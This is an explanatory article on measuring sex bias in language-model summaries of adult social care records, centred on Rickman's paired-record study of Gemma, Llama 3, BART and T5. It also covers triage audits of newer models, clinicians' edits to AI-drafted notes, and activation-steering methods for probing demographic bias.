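The definition compares probabilities because a model that samples its words can write two different summaries of the same record, so one mismatched pair doesn't prove bias. Even over many pairs, the total number of mismatches can hide a bias that is visible when they are counted separately by which patient's summary has the word. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of using "complex" in any summary, whatever the patient's sex. In 1,000 pairs, about 420 will have the word in one summary only, 210 times for the man and 210 times for the woman. If the chance is instead 35% for men and 25% for women, the total is almost the same, at about 425, but the word appears only in the man's summary about 262 times and only in the woman's about 163 times.

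Some audits report only the number of mismatches. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites emergency triage tests in which changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the decisions of five commercial models. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how often the same model changes its decision when the same case is rerun unaltered. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, measures this separately because model outputs are not fully reproducible even at a temperature of 0.

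A BERTScore between the two summaries would have the same weakness. It would show how far they differ, but not which patient got the milder description.

### How Rickman built the pairs

Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people in the care of a London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. Social workers had assessed each person's needs and described them in a "pen portrait". Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words, since longer ones overloaded the graphics card. Rickman also removed duplicates and portraits that would not describe a comparable case if the person's sex were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence.

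Llama 3 first corrected the spelling and punctuation in each portrait, then rewrote the corrected copy for the other sex, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "she" to "he". Correcting the text first kept fixed typos from being mistaken for an effect of sex. Rickman then discarded every pair whose sentences differed in number or word count, ignoring words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 from records about women and 256 from records about men. The average age was 82.5.

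A word count would not catch Llama 3 replacing an adjective with a milder one, but two sentiment classifiers found no significant difference between the male and female versions. Llama 3's own summaries of these pairs did not differ significantly either, though flawed pairs should have affected them too.

Gemma and Llama 3, released in 2024, and BART and T5, released in 2019, summarised both versions of each record at six length settings, from a maximum of 50 tokens to no limit. The 617 records yielded 29,616 summaries, or 3,702 per model for each sex.

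### Sentiment, themes and single words

One of Rickman's three comparisons measured sentiment. Two classifiers, SiEBERT and Regard, scored every sentence from negative to positive, and a regression estimated the effect of the patient's sex for each summarization model. Rickman dropped a third classifier because it scored the male and female inputs differently. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard, on scales from 0 to 1. These differences are statistically significant but small, and the two classifiers' scores are only weakly correlated (0.09).

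To compare themes, Rickman compiled lists of words about physical health, mental health and physical appearance, plus subjective words such as "dirty" and "rude", and counted them in the summaries. Rickman then used chi-squared tests to compare the totals for women and men. Since both versions of the input contained each term equally often, the totals should differ only by chance.

The last comparison covered every word. A word counted as different only if it passed both a test on its total counts and a regression that compared its use within each record. With thousands of words to test, Rickman applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the tests on totals, as CAD does with its displacements. Thirty-four words differed significantly for Gemma, 21 for BART, 2 for T5 and none for Llama 3.

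| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | +5% |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8% |
| Physical appearance terms | 1,832 | 2,014 | +10% |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 | +23% |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 | +35% |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 | +59% |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 | – |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 | −37% |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 | −46% |

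The health gap is one extra physical health term in every five or six men's summaries. The gap for "complex" is larger as a percentage but is only 62 more mentions in 3,702 summaries. The theme tests also make the differences look more certain than they are, because they count each mention as separate evidence even though six summaries for each sex come from the same record. The word-level results are more reliable because a word also had to pass the regression.

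Gemma used "text" more for women because it often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Its wording about men's abilities was also more direct. It used "able" 848 times for men and 689 times for women, while the vaguer "ability" was more common for women.

### Softened and missing needs

In one pair, Gemma summarised the notes of an 84-year-old who lives alone. It described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both descriptions may be true to the notes, but only the man's suggests an unmet need for help. In another pair, the man's summary lists "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" as the conditions treated in hospital after a fall, where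 the woman's has "subsequent health complications". Rickman chose these examples, so the evidence for a pattern has to come from the counts.

A difference like this could mean that Gemma left out a woman's diagnosis or that it invented one for the man. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes and found only 18 cases, 11 of them about women, so the differences in diagnoses come mostly from omission. This check doesn't settle whether Gemma removed "complex" from women's summaries or added it to men's, because the word is a judgement rather than a diagnosis. A third version of each record, with no indication of sex, would help to tell which happened. *EQUITRIAGE* includes one, with the name and gender removed but the age left in.

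Significance tests can also miss differences that matter to a single person. One of BART's summaries for a woman ended with "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the version for a man. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference is not statistically significant, but a care worker who reads the sentence may well act on it.

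Llama 3 summarised the same records without a gap of this kind, using 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men, a difference of less than 1%. Rickman repeated the comparison on about 400 synthetic notes and again found differences in Gemma's summaries but not in Llama 3's. Llama 3's result may not hold for other kinds of text, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in the model when it summarised Wikipedia content.

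### What a change of sex cannot reveal

Because Rickman left out patient descriptions that mention sex-specific body parts, the test can't detect the loss of words like "mastectomy", which disappeared from the chest X-ray reports. *EQUITRIAGE* has the same limitation. It leaves 22 cases unpaired because they involve pregnancy or complaints of the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. An auditor still has to count how many of these words remain in the generated text.

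The test also misses anything a model drops for both sexes. If Gemma had never written "complex" for anyone, the counts for men and women would match. A chest X-ray model that gives every patient one of six stock reports might do very well on such a test, even though it has lost nearly all the radiologists' vocabulary.

Rickman's short portraits are also much easier to switch to the other sex than real care files, which can cover decades. Longer texts are more likely to contain something that wouldn't apply to the other sex, which makes matched pairs harder to create.

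### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the summary test on models from 2025 or 2026. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues at NHS England have released 70 synthetic patients with 20 to 50 hospital notes each. Their software can change a patient's gender throughout the notes, following Rickman's method, so that language models can compare the resulting discharge summaries. They report no results from this comparison. A test on these patients would use far longer records than Rickman's.

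The evidence for newer models comes from triage. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same neurological symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and varied only the patient's age and gender. Wong ran each combination 30 times per model.

| Referred to the emergency room | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
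| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age. They kept a tumour or other mass among the possibilities for men. Some difference in diagnosis is therefore legitimate, and the outputs shouldn't be expected to be identical. The difference in urgency is harder to defend, because the models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for both sexes.

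These results show that large effects of sex persist in newer models, but the tests used only one set of symptoms and a different task, triage. The gap also disappeared at age 65, and most of the people in Rickman's records were much older, so the triage results can't replace a new test on care summaries.

### From a softer summary to less care

Councils in England provide care according to need, and care managers get much of their knowledge of a person's needs from the record. Rickman argues that a summary which understates a woman's needs could delay or reduce her care. In Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*, Rickman says that "access to social care is determined by perceived need". An in-person assessment should correct some false impressions, but Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct them all.

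For this to happen, a council has to use a model with such a bias, the care manager has to rely on the summary instead of the full notes, and the milder wording has to change the decision. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's overview, cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools in social care, with the output going into people's official records. But transcribing a conversation is a different task from summarising old notes, and Rickman's paper doesn't identify any council that uses Gemma.

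Some evidence suggests that wording affects readers, though it doesn't come from studies of care allocation. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study in which calling a patient an "abuser" could evoke stigmatising attitudes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a triage audit in which stigmatising language made AI models recommend less aggressive treatment.

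Softened summaries could plausibly harm the care that women receive, but no published study appears to have measured whether they change it, so the size of any harm is unknown. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 39 social workers at 17 local authorities, reports that councils are not collecting this evidence. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* describes the councils' evaluations as focused on efficiency rather than on the people who receive care.

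### What clinicians change before they sign

A person usually reviews AI-written notes before they enter the record. Zhou and colleagues measured how this review affects stigmatising language by comparing AI drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. The drafts came from two commercial tools that turn recorded consultations into notes. Outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine tried these tools between late 2023 and mid-2025. The comparison covers 66,297 note sections and uses a list of 251 terms.

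The share of sections containing at least one listed term rose from 21.4% before editing to 24.0% afterwards. In 4,074 sections a term appeared only in the final version, and in 2,371 only in the draft. Altogether, clinicians removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253.

Many of these terms are harmless in context. The most common one in the drafts was "control", which accounts for over a third of all mentions and often describes something like blood pressure. The list also includes "failure", as in heart failure, and "non-alcoholic". More than a quarter of the terms clinicians added were "states" or "apparently", which can cast doubt on a patient's account but can also just report it. Clinicians rarely added plainly judgemental terms, such as "unreliable" (13 times) or "poor historian" (11 times), which means a patient who gives a confused account.

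The study may also undercount removals, because Zhou and colleagues excluded 32,034 sections whose final text was empty, and in some of those the clinician may have discarded the whole draft. Even so, the results give no reason to assume human review reliably removes loaded wording. Zhou and colleagues didn't break the results down by patient sex, so it is unknown whether the edits widen or narrow a gap between women and men.

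Omissions may be harder to correct than loaded words. The clinicians in this study had been present at the consultation, so they could notice that something was missing. A care manager who reads a summary of someone else's notes sees only one version, and can't tell from the phrase "medical history" that a man's summary would have said "complex".

### Changing the sex inside the model

Researchers can also change the patient's sex without editing the pronouns in a record one by one. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, because the method requires access to these numbers.

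They first had the model write short descriptions of invented patients. When the prompt named multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, recorded the activations for "Male", and inserted them while the model was processing the name of the disease. To find the place where this had the most effect, they calculated a rewrite score:

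$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male})-p(\text{Male})}{1-p(\text{Male})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "Male" before the change and $p_*$ the probability after it. An increase from 0.06 to 0.53 gives a score of 0.5, and an increase to 1 gives a score of 1. Inserting activations at a single middle layer, at the last part of the disease's name, worked best. Doubling their strength made the model describe every patient as a man, while the rest of the description stayed much the same.

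Activations taken from the word "prostate" worked just as well. They also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar professions. So a clinical term can signal the patient's sex to a model without any explicit demographic term. This is another reason to keep sex-specific clinical terms out of paired records, because "he" next to "hysterectomy" gives the model conflicting signals.

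To look for bias, Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced gendered words with "patient", and inserted either "male" or "female" activations into the model. They then asked it whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes more often with the female activations, by an average of 3.5 percentage points across four prompts. Stating the sex in the prompt instead gave a gap of 3.6 points. Some gendered words may have remained in the summaries, since a sample prompt in the paper's appendix still contains "woman".

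In principle, this method could be used on the records that Rickman had to exclude. An auditor could leave "mastectomy" in the text, shift the model towards "male" or "female", and check whether the word still appears in the summary. Ahsan and colleagues didn't try this. They tested one model, did not examine summaries, and left sex-specific conditions such as pregnancy out of the depression test.
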